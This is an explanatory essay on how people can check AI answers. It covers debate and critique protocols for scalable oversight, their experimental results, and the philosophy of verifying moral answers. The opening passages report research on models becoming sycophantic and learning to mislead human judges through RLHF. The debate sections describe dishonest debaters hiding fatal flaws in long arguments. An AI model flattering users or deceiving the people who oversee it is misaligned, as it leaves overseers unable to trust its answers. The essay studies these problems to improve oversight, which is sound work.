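Written answers can mislead people in similar ways, and it is harder to identify an equivalent of those lines for them. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* finds that people's preferences partly favour answers that flatter or agree with the user, and that training on such preferences sometimes makes a model less truthful. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports that after a model was trained on human approval, its answers were no more accurate, but its wrong answers convinced people more often. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the general method that produced the backflip.

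The second result is disputed. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll point out that most of the stories in the reading-comprehension experiments were cut too short for the model to find the answers, and that the reward model saw no story at all. Under those conditions, a model can earn reward only by sounding convincing. In one version of the experiment, Chandna and colleagues gave both models the full story, used a newer language model and wrote better instructions. Training then raised accuracy to over 70%. They did not repeat the tests with human judges, and they accept that training on approval can teach a model to mislead people.

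## Critique and debate as help for a judge who does not know the answer

If one AI system might mislead a person, she can ask another to look for its mistakes. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) cites earlier experiments in which critiques by language models helped people find flaws in summaries and computer code. But the critics could also report problems that did not exist, and a judge who knows too little to check the original answer may also be unable to check the criticism.

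Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, propose a way for a judge to learn from two AI systems without trusting either. Each system answers the same question. They then take turns making short statements, and the judge decides which one gave the most true and useful information. Only one can win, and training rewards winning. The proposal depends on the claim that in this game it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

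"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of a judge who asks where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. The judge leans towards Bali because it sounds warmer. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side has nothing to add that could change the judge's mind. It should not end as soon as the judge feels sure, because she might have felt sure of Bali at first and of Alaska after Alice's objection.

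If Alice gives up on Alaska and suggests Hawaii, she loses, because Bob's suggestion of Bali was enough to beat her first answer. So she is safe only if she opens with the best destination, since Bob can beat any other by naming a better one. The judge must be able to compare two destinations once she has heard the relevant facts, but she doesn't have to know which destination is best.

### Narrowing a dispute to one number

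Irving and colleagues use prime numbers to show how a debate can reduce a large question to one the judge can check. Suppose the judge asks how many primes are below 64. The correct answer is 18, but Alice says 19. The judge can add small numbers and test whether a single number is prime, but she doesn't want to test all 64. She asks Alice to split her total between the lower and upper halves of the range, and Bob, the other debater, chooses which half to dispute. They repeat this until one number is left.

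| Range in dispute | Alice's total | Alice's split | Half that Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–63 | 19 | 11 + 8 | 32–63 |
| 32–63 | 8 | 4 + 4 | 48–63 |
| 48–63 | 4 | 1 + 3 | 56–63 |
| 56–63 | 3 | 1 + 2 | 60–63 |
| 60–63 | 2 | 1 + 1 | 62–63 |
| 62–63 | 1 | 0 + 1 | 63 |

Alice now has to claim that 63 is prime. The judge divides it by 7, gets 9, and gives the win to Bob, after doing six additions and one division in all. Alice could have put the extra prime somewhere else, but she could not have avoided it, because if a total is wrong, the count for at least one of its halves must be wrong too. Doubling the range adds only one row, so a dispute about the primes below 10¹⁰⁰ would take about 332 rows.

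If Alice had said 18 and given the true count for each half every time she split it, Bob would have lost whichever half he disputed. The judge would have accepted 18 without counting the primes, because Bob had tried to refute it and failed. That is a good reason only if Bob could have found an error if there had been one. He beat the false answer because he knew the true count for each half.

Practical disputes can narrow in the same way. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, imagine one system submitting a large change to a program and another reviewing it. The reviewer objects that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first system traces the calculation, and the reviewer disputes a step that uses code from a shared library. The first system cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that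 the company runs a different version. The judge can look up the version without reading the rest of the program.

### What perfect debaters could settle

Irving and colleagues compare debate with the classes of complexity theory. Let H be a judge who answers yes or no in polynomial time. If one system supplies a certificate x for a question q, the judge can settle the questions in NP. If an opponent may reply with y, the answer is yes when

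there is an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) is true.

Each further statement adds another "there is" or "for every". When the number of statements can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate covers PSPACE, the class of yes-or-no questions that a computer can settle with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE includes questions about how many primes are in a range and who can force a win at Go when the rules limit the number of turns.

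The theorem makes the very strong assumptions that both debaters have unlimited computing power and always make the best possible statement, and that the judge never misapplies H. In an ordinary game of Go, a bad move can win because the opponent misses the right reply, but a perfect player would never miss it. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and do not expect real systems to reach all of PSPACE.

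"AI Safety via Debate" reports a simple experiment with pictures of handwritten digits. A judge program that saw six random pixels of a picture identified the digit 59.4% of the time. Two other programs then saw the whole picture, argued for different digits, and took turns revealing three pixels each to the judge. The honest program beat all nine possible false digits on 88.9% of the pictures. When the liar did not have to commit to one false digit in advance, the figure fell to 74.4%. The judge always saw the true pixels, so the experiment did not test debates in words, where a debater can lie about almost anything.

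### Flaws that neither side can find

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano tested debate with human judges and debaters, often on physics questions. They found that a dishonest debater can often build a long argument that contains a fatal error but gives no clue to where the error is. They call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

A slightly tightened version of their illustration uses a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. The dishonest debater says the number is prime. She picks some X and claims that the number has no prime factor below X, and that it has none between X and the number's square root. One of these claims must be false. Her opponent knows that the number is not prime, because fast tests can show this without finding a factor. But he does not know which claim to dispute. If he always knew, he could find the factor by halving the range again and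 again, as Bob did with the primes below 64.

The honest debater can offer a proof that the test is reliable. The dishonest one replies that this proof contains a mistake somewhere, though she can't say where either. The judge then has two long arguments, each with an opponent who insists that it contains a flaw. Barnes and Christiano admit that the judge could probably separate these two, since a mistake in a short proof should be much easier to find than a factor of a huge number. But as far as they could tell, a debater could build false arguments that looked just like honest ones for every physics question they had studied.

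A dishonest debater can pick a smaller claim that would probably be true if her answer were right, but has about an even chance of being true if her answer is wrong. She argues for that claim, uses it to support her answer, and repeats this with other claims. If her answer is wrong, she soon has several false premises to work with, and her opponent may not know which ones are false.

Checking steps at random doesn't help much. If one step in 1,000 is false, a judge who checks 20 of them will find the false one 2% of the time. To find it reliably, the judge would have to check nearly all of them, and a judge who could do that would not need a debate.

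The theorem about PSPACE avoids this problem by giving the honest side unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano conclude that if the debaters are limited to polynomial time, the judge can trust only conclusions in MA, a class like NP except that the checker may make random choices and has a small chance of error. Debate would then settle little more than a written certificate could. That limit would exclude much of what experts know, because an expert may have good grounds for 90% confidence in an answer without being able to lay them out in steps a layperson could check.

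Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, designed debates that an honest side can win with a polynomial number of steps, even against an opponent who uses exponentially many. However, the debaters must write out the complete argument in a form that people can judge. In the software example, the program's author would have to document how and why every part of it works.

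### Estimating where the flaw might be

The prover-estimator debate of 2025 keeps the short format but changes Bob's task. Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, describe the steps:

1. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into smaller claims.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each smaller claim is true.
3. Alice picks one of them and says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or right.
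4. The debate continues with that claim, and in the last round the judge decides whether the remaining claim is true.

In each round, the judge also checks whether Bob's new probabilities fit the one he gave for the larger claim. Alice gains points if they are off in the direction she predicted and loses points otherwise. The stakes multiply from round to round, so one late success outweighs all her earlier losses.

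Bob no longer has to find the flaw. In the example of the 617-digit number, he can assign each of Alice's two claims a probability of about 50%. Unless Alice knows more than he does about where the factor lies, she can only guess whether his probabilities are too high or too low, so on average she gains nothing. Brown-Cohen and Irving prove that Bob can always find probabilities of this kind with computing effort comparable to Alice's.

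But Bob can use the same method against a correct argument. Suppose Alice has a valid proof of 1,000 steps, and Bob gives each step a 99.5% chance of being right, independently of the others. The chance that they are all right is then 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.7%, and yet none of his numbers is far from the truth. To be sure of winning, Alice needs what the researchers call a stable argument, one whose conclusion survives small changes in the probabilities. Three independent pieces of evidence, each 90% likely to be sound, show the difference. If her conclusion needs all three, its probability is 0.9³, or 73%. If any two are enough, it is

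0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 97%.

When no stable argument exists, the method rejects true claims along with false ones. Brown-Cohen and Irving consider this the safer error. They prove that a stable argument exists whenever enough independent evidence supports a claim, but they leave open how often real questions have such evidence.

Barnes admired the mathematics but replied that it should not change anyone's view of the problem much. She thought that the stability condition excludes any proof that needs every step to be correct, and that the method does not solve the examples she and Christiano had used to introduce the problem. Irving agreed and added that Bob must know roughly what Alice knows, because a much stronger Alice could find arguments that Bob could not defend against.

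An error in a technical argument can stay hidden for a long time, as one did in this paper. The main theorem in an earlier version was wrong because of how it defined stability. Three researchers who are now co-authors found the mistake and fixed it.

### People who began with the wrong belief

Experimenters usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues unopposed for one answer, often a wrong one. In the best-known experiments of 2023 and 2024, judges answered questions about a long passage that only the advisers could read. Judges were more accurate after a debate than after a consultancy. The advantage shrank when judges could read the passage too, and Elasky and colleagues infer that the debaters had helped partly by quoting evidence.

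In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) relied on the judges' lack of expertise rather than hiding information from them. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten little-known scientific and technological developments. For example, someone who thinks that supersonic airliners never existed is likely to accept the false claim that American policy in the 1970s concerned only exploratory research. The policy in fact restricted an existing market. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each argued for one of the statements in a pair, in three turns of at most 100 words.

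The study had 507 participants, divided among five conditions. About half the people in each condition started with a false belief about the general topic. Everyone chose a statement before hearing any argument and chose again afterwards. Among those who read an ordinary debate, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among those who questioned a single consultant, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

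In the debate group, 38 of the 92 people answered correctly before the debate and 53 did afterwards. The improvement is statistically significant, but the group started below 50%, so people who ignored the debate and tossed a coin would also have improved on average. Ninety-two people tossing coins would get 53 or more answers right about 9% of the time. The study therefore gives better evidence that debate weakens false beliefs than that it enables people to tell which side is right. The consultancy group also started with fewer wrong answers to correct than the debate group.

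People who were more confident after the debate were right more often. In a larger pool that included people who later discussed the debate in groups, 61.3% of all judgements were right, compared with 75% of those with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100. These high-confidence judgements made up only 28% of the total.

Carro and colleagues also tried language models as judges, with mixed results. The table covers models that judged without instruction about what to believe.

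| Judge | Right before the debate | Right after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the changes for GPT-5.2 and Gemma-3-4B were statistically significant. The models' training data had probably included most of the facts, so debate could add little to what they knew but could still lead them to abandon correct answers. The researchers also instructed some models to hold false beliefs. Debate then corrected Gemini 2.5 Pro in some cases but made GPT-5.2 more likely to choose the false statement.

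These results cover fairly simple factual claims. Carro and colleagues wrote the statements themselves and did not have experts verify them.

### When a critic helps a model judge

Elasky and colleagues studied harder tasks whose answers a program could mark. They used 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver has to infer a rule from examples of coloured grids. A stronger model proposed and defended a solution. In the debates, a critic then agreed or disagreed with the solution, based on its own assessment. A weaker model, which could see the whole task and the proposed answer, gave the verdict.

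The researchers scored the judges by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for identifying correct answers and for identifying wrong ones. They also reviewed transcripts to see how often a judge that reached the right verdict had worked through the answer itself.

| Proposer and critic / judge | Task | Gain from debate over consultancy, in points | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
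|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The gains in the top three rows are statistically significant, though the Qwen3.5-122B gain fell to 7.3 points when the judge had simpler instructions. In these rows, debate made the judge 7 to 10 percentage points less likely to approve a wrong answer and hardly changed how often it rejected a right one.

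Every proposer, including those in the bottom two rows, was better at checking solutions than at producing them, so the generation-verification gap did not predict whether debate would help. Debate helped when the critic could tell right answers from wrong ones better than the judge could alone, which was not the case in the bottom two rows. Judges in those rows also tended to summarise the critic instead of checking what it said. Because these two failures occurred together, five pairings can't show which mattered more. The three successful pairings also used the most capable models.

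Where debate helped, the judge's score came within 3 points of the critic's, so simply accepting the critic's verdict would have worked about as well. A judge that checks for itself should matter more when the critic is dishonest, but these critics were not told to deceive.

Most of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement. Removing all the later rebuttals made no measurable difference, and adding a second consultant instead of a critic did not provide the same benefit. For tasks like these, Elasky and colleagues suggest a shorter procedure in which the judge receives an answer and one independent critique. They also advise developers to measure beforehand whether the critic outperforms the judge, which requires an answer key.

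In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) have two advisers cooperate instead of compete. The advisers may change their minds, and they try to find the crux, the premise or step on which their disagreement depends. On expert-level questions, judges reached 62.1% accuracy this way and 49.2% after an ordinary debate. However, when the advisers agree, the judge will usually accept their answer, so the judge's accuracy depends mostly on the advisers. Jiang and colleagues assume that the advisers follow instructions and reason reliably, but a judge who distrusts them cannot assume this.

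### Questioning a single model

Most people who use AI question only one system. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, treat such a conversation as an interactive proof, a method from complexity theory in which a weak verifier questions a powerful prover. Random questions protect the verifier because the prover cannot prepare for them. Adi Shamir proved in 1990 that interactive proofs also work for every problem in PSPACE, so in theory one untrusted adviser can be as useful as two.

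In their main example, a model proposes a conference schedule and claims that it has no conflicts. Before the conversation, the organiser lists every requirement, such as that speaker Lee's two sessions must not overlap. In each round she picks a requirement at random, asks the model for the relevant entries and compares them with her own records. She rejects the schedule as soon as a check fails. If the list has J requirements and the schedule breaks at least one, a check she carries out correctly has at least a 1/J chance of exposing a conflict, whatever the model replies.

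The organiser may also make mistakes. If she carries out each check correctly with probability at least c, a faulty schedule passes a round with probability at most

1 − c/J.

With 100 requirements and c = 0.9, the limit is 0.991, so she would need 332 passes in a row to bring the chance of accepting a faulty schedule below 5%. Going through all 100 requirements twice would be quicker and, if her mistakes are independent, would miss a single conflict only 1% of the time. Random questions save work when each has a good chance of exposing any error. Freivalds' test exposes a wrong matrix product at least half the time, so with c = 0.9 the limit is 1 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55, and six passes are enough.

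Extra checks also give a true claim more chances to fail. Even if the model always answers well, a person who is 90% reliable on each check will carry out all six correctly only 53% of the time (0.9⁶). At 99% reliability, the figure is 94%.

Zhang and colleagues have not tested the method on people. They report simulations in which one model questioned another, but the questioner chose its own questions, so the guarantee did not apply. On a set of difficult science questions, 93.5% of the answers that Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted from a stronger model without revision were right, compared with 51.1% of the rest. On Humanity's Last Exam, which is harder, Haiku accepted 32% of the wrong first answers and only 25% of the right ones, so a conversation that looks like careful questioning can still favour wrong answers.

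### What the judge has to supply

The judge needs to understand less of the subject than one might expect. Irving and colleagues imagine a dispute over a proof thousands of pages long that narrows to four statements: the free functor is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, forgetful functors are unique, left adjoints are unique, and therefore the free functor is unique. A judge who has never heard of functors can see that the conclusion follows. But if the debaters disagree about whether left adjoints are unique, they have to continue until they reach a claim she can settle.

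Some disputes never reach a point the judge can check, because she lacks access to the facts. Two systems cannot usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if nobody shows the judge the coin. In the software example, she must be able to find out for herself which version of the library the company runs.

The judge also has to accept a good argument when she dislikes its conclusion. People tend to judge arguments by whether they already believe the conclusion, and Irving and colleagues suggest using several judges to reduce this. Carro and colleagues found some support for the idea. Combining people's verdicts raised accuracy from 43.1% to 62.5% with majority voting, and from 45.8% to 65.3% with votes weighted by confidence. But voting cannot correct a mistake that most of the judges share.

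Finally, the judge has to keep track of the question being debated. In Barnes and Christiano's debates, dishonest debaters used ambiguous words and chose the meaning later, once they knew which one helped them. The researchers' remedy was to save a copy of the debater at each statement, so that the opponent could ask the copy what it had meant. The judge still had to notice when two explanations conflicted. Some questions also depend on what the judge wants. Alice and Bob can tell her how long a passport takes and how cold Alaska is in February, but she has to decide how much she cares about being warm.

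## Whether a moral answer can be checked

A traveller can consult her own taste to decide how much she cares about being warm, but people usually expect a moral answer to rest on more than taste. Suppose the ward manager asks an AI system whether it is fair to give nurses with young children every Christmas Day off, and it answers no. She can check whether a rota is lawful by counting nights, but no obvious count would show whether this answer is right. She might instead ask whether the system is a good judge of such questions, which is roughly how people choose a doctor.

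### How a novice can confirm an eclipse

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a layperson can reasonably choose between two experts who contradict each other. The layperson he describes has no opinions about the subject, or too little confidence in her opinions to use them. She may still know something about the experts, such as who pays them. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies.

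A novice's best evidence about an expert may be the expert's track record. But to score past answers she seems to need the right ones, which she doesn't have. Goldman replies that a novice may later be able to check a claim that she can't check now. His example is the prediction of a solar eclipse in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on April 22, 2130. In 2000 an ordinary person could only guess whether it was true, but on the day anyone in Santa Fe will be able to tell. If someone's predictions of this kind keep coming true, a novice who knows no astronomy can conclude that the person has special knowledge.

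Repairs allow the same kind of check. Someone who can't mend an air conditioner can still tell whether it works after the mechanic leaves. Goldman adds that lucky guesses are unlikely when a question has many possible answers. A person who answers ten yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin will get them all right about once in a thousand tries. If only one of 10,000 medicines cures an illness, a random choice has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding it.

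Novices can seldom get such records. Jurors, for example, can't research the expert witnesses. But experts whose records people have checked can train others and vouch for them, so a few good records can support trust in many more people.

### McGrath's missing independent check

Sarah McGrath, a philosopher at Princeton, argues that moral expertise has no equivalent of that day in Santa Fe. Sherman (2014), in *Moral Disagreement and Epistemic Advantages*, discusses her argument, which runs roughly as follows:

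1. A belief is not knowledge if other people reject it and the believer has no more reason to suspect an error in their judgement than in her own.
2. On contested moral questions, she would have more reason only if she could tell who the moral experts are.
3. Nobody is in a position to tell.
4. So contested moral beliefs are not knowledge.

McGrath supports the third step by saying there is no "independent check, one not itself subject to significant controversy" on who gets moral questions right. She adds that philosophers have studied these questions thoroughly and still disagree. The public also argues about evolution, but a layperson can find out that nearly all the relevant experts agree about it.

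McGrath allows that moral experts may exist, and her argument covers only contested questions. She is not a sceptic about morality in general. In her later book, *Moral Knowledge*, she adopts the working hypothesis that people can gain moral knowledge in any of the ways they gain ordinary empirical knowledge, according to a review by Phillips (2020).

Sherman thinks the argument has unwelcome results. If everyone's moral judgement deserves equal weight, a person should usually adopt the view of a large majority. Sherman is inclined to think that human cloning isn't wrong in itself, but an American poll found a large majority against it, so he would have to become highly confident of a view he now doubts.

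Nathan King, another philosopher, replied to McGrath with the example of the abolitionists. They had good reason to think that money from the slave trade was distorting their opponents' moral judgement, so they had more reason to suspect an error in their opponents' judgement than in their own. McGrath accepted this. As Sherman points out, no independent check shows that money distorts moral views in particular, but plenty of evidence, such as the drug studies, shows that it distorts other views.

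This concession is important because it means a person can find grounds for distrusting a moral judgement without knowing the right answer. McGrath then asks whether anyone can name a current controversy in which one side clearly depends on bad arguments, false information or obvious bias. Sherman tentatively suggests same-sex marriage and the equal treatment of women as examples. Even if he is right, the method only rules out bad judges, and a judge with no stake in the question can still get it wrong.

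Some philosophers reply more directly that we can check moral advice by looking at the lives of people who take it. Suppose a man follows a friend's advice to stop lying to his brother, nothing else important changes, and the brothers get on much better. That is some evidence that the advice was good. If most people the friend advises see similar improvements, a plausible explanation is that the friend has moral insight.

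Anyone making this check must assume that getting on better is good, which few people would dispute. The method is weaker when doing the right thing harms the person who does it. A nurse who reports a dangerous surgeon may lose her job and her friends, and anyone who judged the advice by how her life went afterwards would conclude that she should have kept quiet.

### Cholbi's credentials problem

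A related difficulty, which Michael Cholbi calls the credentials problem, is Meno's question about recognition applied to moral advisers. Moral experts don't need anyone else's expertise. People who do need it know too little to tell whether advice on a complex question is correct, so they can't tell whether the adviser is an expert.

The problem is less severe for people who already know some moral truths. Cholbi (2018) himself says in *Why Moral Expertise Needs Moral Theory* that basic moral knowledge is widespread, and that few people are unaware of the presumptions against deceiving or injuring others. The ward manager can therefore reject an adviser who sees nothing wrong with lying to patients. She needs help when such presumptions conflict, for instance when the truth would badly frighten a dying man. Good advice on easy questions may be only weak evidence that an adviser will handle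 these conflicts well.

Cholbi also explains why moral theories are harder to test than scientific ones. He is answering Dien Ho, who pointed out that quantum mechanics and general relativity are incompatible, yet nobody doubts that there are expert physicists. Cholbi replies that this kind of disagreement is harmless when rival theories agree on what people will observe. In ethics the closest thing to an observation is a judgement about a case, and people go to moral experts because they disagree about cases.

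For example, utilitarianism, the theory that people should do whatever most promotes welfare, implies that it can be permissible to hasten the death of a terminally ill patient who asks for it. Someone who finds that plausible counts it in the theory's favour, while someone who finds it abhorrent counts it against the theory. Two physicists who disagreed about a meter reading could look at the meter again, but these two people have no comparable instrument to check.

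Cholbi concludes that a moral expert has to give reasons as well as verdicts. A novice could examine these reasons even if she could never have thought of them, so they would work somewhat like a certificate. But he notes that on some accounts of morality an expert may have little to offer. Jonathan Dancy holds that general principles have almost no role in moral thought, because a fact that counts in favour of one action can count against another. If Dancy is right, a wise person might judge every case correctly yet have no principle to show anyone who doubted her.

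Lohmar (2021), in *Future Selves and Present Moral Philosophers*, tries to identify better judges by how they prepare, without scoring their answers. Before an important moral decision, people gather facts, look for bias in themselves, think about similar cases and talk to others. They do this because they expect their future selves to judge better. Moral philosophers do the same for much longer, and they have training, a literature and critical colleagues. Lohmar infers that philosophers are more reliable than the average person.

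Preparation surely removes some mistakes. But if philosophers split evenly on a yes-or-no question, half of them are wrong whichever answer is true, so on average they are no more accurate on that question than if they had guessed, despite their preparation. Lohmar's argument is more convincing for questions on which people start out ignorant or careless than for those that still divide people who have thought about them for decades.

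### What would make a moral answer correct

Whether a moral answer can be checked also depends on whether moral claims state facts. McGrath gives an example in *Sarah McGrath*, an interview with Pierson and Gibert. A man turns left because his wife, who has a better sense of direction, tells him to. This seems sensible. Another man sees nothing wrong with eating meat but takes his wife's word that it is wrong, even though he knows all the nonmoral facts she knows. This seems odd, and one explanation is that there is no moral fact for her to be better at detecting.

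McGrath thinks that there are moral facts, and in *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism* (2011) she presented the oddness of moral deference as a problem for that view. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* offers the explanation that it is strange, on any subject, to defer to someone who is no better placed than you are. For example, two people looking out of the same window shouldn't need to ask each other about the weather.

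Moral realists, as Prabhpal Singh defines them, hold that moral claims are true or false, that some are true, and that their truth does not depend on anyone's attitudes or opinions. If they are right, the AI's answer about Christmas could be correct even if every nurse on the ward rejected it, but a checker would have no accepted test for whether it was. Williamson (2022), in *Unexceptional Moral Knowledge*, argues that if there are moral truths, people know some of them. He may well be right, but a checker who doesn't already know the answer needs to be shown that it is correct, and a person who knows it may be unable to show this to anyone who starts from different judgements.

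Another view is that moral facts are facts about what people would value if they were well informed and had thought for long enough. The AI's answer is then a kind of prediction, and the manager could test it roughly. She could tell the nurses who has worked each Christmas for the past ten years, let them argue about it for a month, and then ask what they think. On this view, Lohmar's better-prepared future self is the equivalent of Goldman's eclipse, because the earlier claim was about her verdict.

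Nobody reflects under ideal conditions, so the test is always incomplete. Its result might depend on which argument the nurses heard first. The practitioners changed their criteria while grading tweets, which shows that reflection can alter a standard as well as reveal it. And if the parents and the other nurses settled on different views, someone would have to decide whose views to use.

A moral answer would be easiest to check if cultural relativism were true. On that view, a moral claim is true when it fits the moral code of a particular culture, and a good survey could establish whether it does. But the view also implies that an abolitionist in a society that approved of slavery was mistaken, which most people find very hard to accept.

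Emotivists deny that moral claims state facts. On their view, someone who says the rota is unfair is expressing disapproval of it. Disapproval can't be true or false the way a forecast can, so "correct" would have to mean something else. The manager could still ask whether the disapproval depends on a false belief, whether the speaker also disapproves of similar rotas, and whether she would still disapprove after hearing from the people affected. These tests are useful, but two people with opposite attitudes could both pass them.

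One of the main arguments against moral realism is based on disagreement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Epistemology* describes the argument that the best explanation of deep moral disagreement is either that there are no moral facts or that they vary between social groups. *Moral Skepticism* (2014) adds that people often have no argument for their moral views except intuitions that others don't share, and that these views often seem to reflect private interest or custom. A realist can answer that moral facts exist and that interest and custom lead people to miss them. Neither side has a test that would settle the dispute, so anyone checking a moral answer has to do so without knowing which side is right.

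### Settled cases, agreement and coherence

Evaluators can check an AI system against some moral judgements, much as a cook can check a new kitchen scale with a known weight. For example, nearly everyone agrees that torturing someone for fun is wrong. A system that approved of it would fail the check, whichever account of morality is correct.

Passing such a test proves little, because a model can learn these answers from almost any large collection of human writing. The answers treated as settled can also be wrong. David Killoren claims that most people in history whose judgement we have reason to respect probably found slavery acceptable. Sherman doubts this, partly because the surviving opinions come mainly from the powerful, who profited from slavery. Either way, if slaveholders had written the list of settled cases, an abolitionist would have failed the test.

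The manager could also consult several advisers and see whether they agree. Goldman shows that agreement between experts may add no evidence. The weight of an expert's opinion on a claim H depends on how much more likely the expert is to believe H when it is true than when it is false. Suppose the first expert believes H with probability 80% if it is true and 20% if it is false. Her opinion multiplies the odds on H by 80/20 = 4, so a manager who started at 50% should move to 80%. If a second, equally reliable expert independently reaches the same view, the odds rise to 16 to 1, or 94%. But if he would have repeated her opinion whether or not it was true, the ratio for his opinion is 1, and the manager should stay at 80%.

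A partly independent second expert adds more evidence than a follower but less than a fully independent expert. If he agrees with the first expert 90% of the time when she is right and 60% when she is wrong, his agreement multiplies the odds that she is right by 1.5, raising them to 6 to 1, or about 86%. AI models trained on much of the same text may be more like the follower than the independent expert. Five answers from such models that the Christmas policy is unfair may give the manager little more evidence than one.

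Philosophers more often use what John Rawls called reflective equilibrium, adjusting general principles and judgements about cases until they fit together. Suppose the manager starts with the principle that parents of young children should have Christmas off. She then thinks of a nurse without children who has worked the last six Christmases and whose father is dying. Making him work a seventh seems plainly unfair. She could change her judgement about him, but she is more likely to change the principle, perhaps by giving parents some priority but limiting how many Christmases in a row anyone has to work. She then tries the new principle on other cases.

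This process can expose a bad answer. If the AI says that the policy is unfair because family circumstances should never affect a rota, she can ask whether it would also refuse leave to the man with the dying father. But someone who starts with different judgements may reach a different equilibrium that is just as consistent. Like a set of forecasts, a moral outlook can be consistent and still mistaken. *Where does moral knowledge come from?*, a commentary on McGrath's book, endorses her criticism that the method does not explain where moral knowledge comes from. The method can improve a set of judgements only if some of them were worth keeping.

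### Checking the facts in a moral argument

Many moral arguments depend on non-moral facts, which can often be checked in the ordinary way. McGrath distinguishes pure moral deference, where one person relies on another's moral judgement alone, from impure moral deference, where she relies on the other's knowledge of the facts. Her example of the impure kind is a student who believes a history professor about which Nazi was the worst. The professor knows more than the student about what each man did, but need not be a better judge of evil.

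Suppose the AI had instead defended the Christmas policy like this:

1. Nurses without young children don't much mind working at Christmas.
2. It is fair to give unpopular shifts to the people who mind them least.
3. So it is fair to give parents of young children the day off.

The manager can see that the conclusion follows, at least if the parents do mind. She can test the first line by asking the nurses, and if half of them say they mind a great deal, the argument fails. Asking them won't settle the second line. She has to decide whether she accepts it, and she may have doubts when she notices that it rewards people for complaining.

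Such checks have mattered in real disputes. Sherman points out that false claims about race helped support American slavery, and evidence against those claims removed some of the arguments for it. But refuting an argument is easier than establishing the opposite conclusion. If the nurses do mind working at Christmas, the policy might still be fair for another reason.

### A standard that people carry but cannot state

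The manager's doubts about the second line may come from a moral standard that the manager can't write down. Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in his 2008 essay *Could Anything Be Right?* that people have such a standard. When he was younger, he believed that he knew nothing about morality, and that for all he knew it might require human extinction. He came to think that this was confused. He borrows an example from the philosopher Donald Davidson, in which someone thinks that beavers are white, weigh 300 pounds and live in deserts. That person isn't thinking about beavers at all, so he doesn't have false beliefs about them. Similarly, a person with no true beliefs about what is right would not be asking about rightness.

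Yudkowsky concludes that anyone who wonders what is right already has a starting point in the way her own mind responds to moral arguments. She can question any part of it, but only by using the rest.

This answers Meno's paradox much as Gail Fine did, on the grounds that an inquirer needs some information but not the answer. It explains how someone can look for a moral answer and how she might recognise one. It also fits the common experience of hearing an argument for the first time and seeing that it changes one's whole view of the question.

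It is less helpful to someone who has to give a verdict. The boy in the *Meno* could confirm that he had found the right square by counting triangles, but the manager has only her own response, and a persuasive argument might produce the same response as a good one. If her standard is whatever she would accept after long reflection, her reaction today is only evidence of what that would be. A realist would add that the standard itself could be mistaken. Even if two people with different standards each correctly recognise what fits their own, they will still disagree.

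There is also evidence that moral reactions are unreliable. *The (un)reliability of moral judgments*, a survey of research, finds reasons for doubt in experiments and in theories of how moral faculties developed. It considers several replies, such as that the experiments are flawed or that people can overcome the problem with effort, and concludes that it is not yet clear whether any succeeds.

### What studies of AI moral judgement measure

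Researchers who test AI systems on moral questions usually use other people's opinions as the standard. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveyed 69 papers published between 2020 and 2025. The table shows how many used each kind of measure. Many used more than one.

| What researchers scored | Papers | What a high score shows |
|---|---|---|
| Match with a reference verdict | 52 | Agreement with the crowd or experts who supplied it |
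| Same verdict on similar or repeated questions | 28 | Consistency |
| Quality of the reasoning | 27 | Usually, that human readers thought well of it |
| Verdict within reasonable limits | 10 | No plainly unacceptable answers |
| Comparison with human answers, without labels | 7 | That the answers seem human, or better than human |

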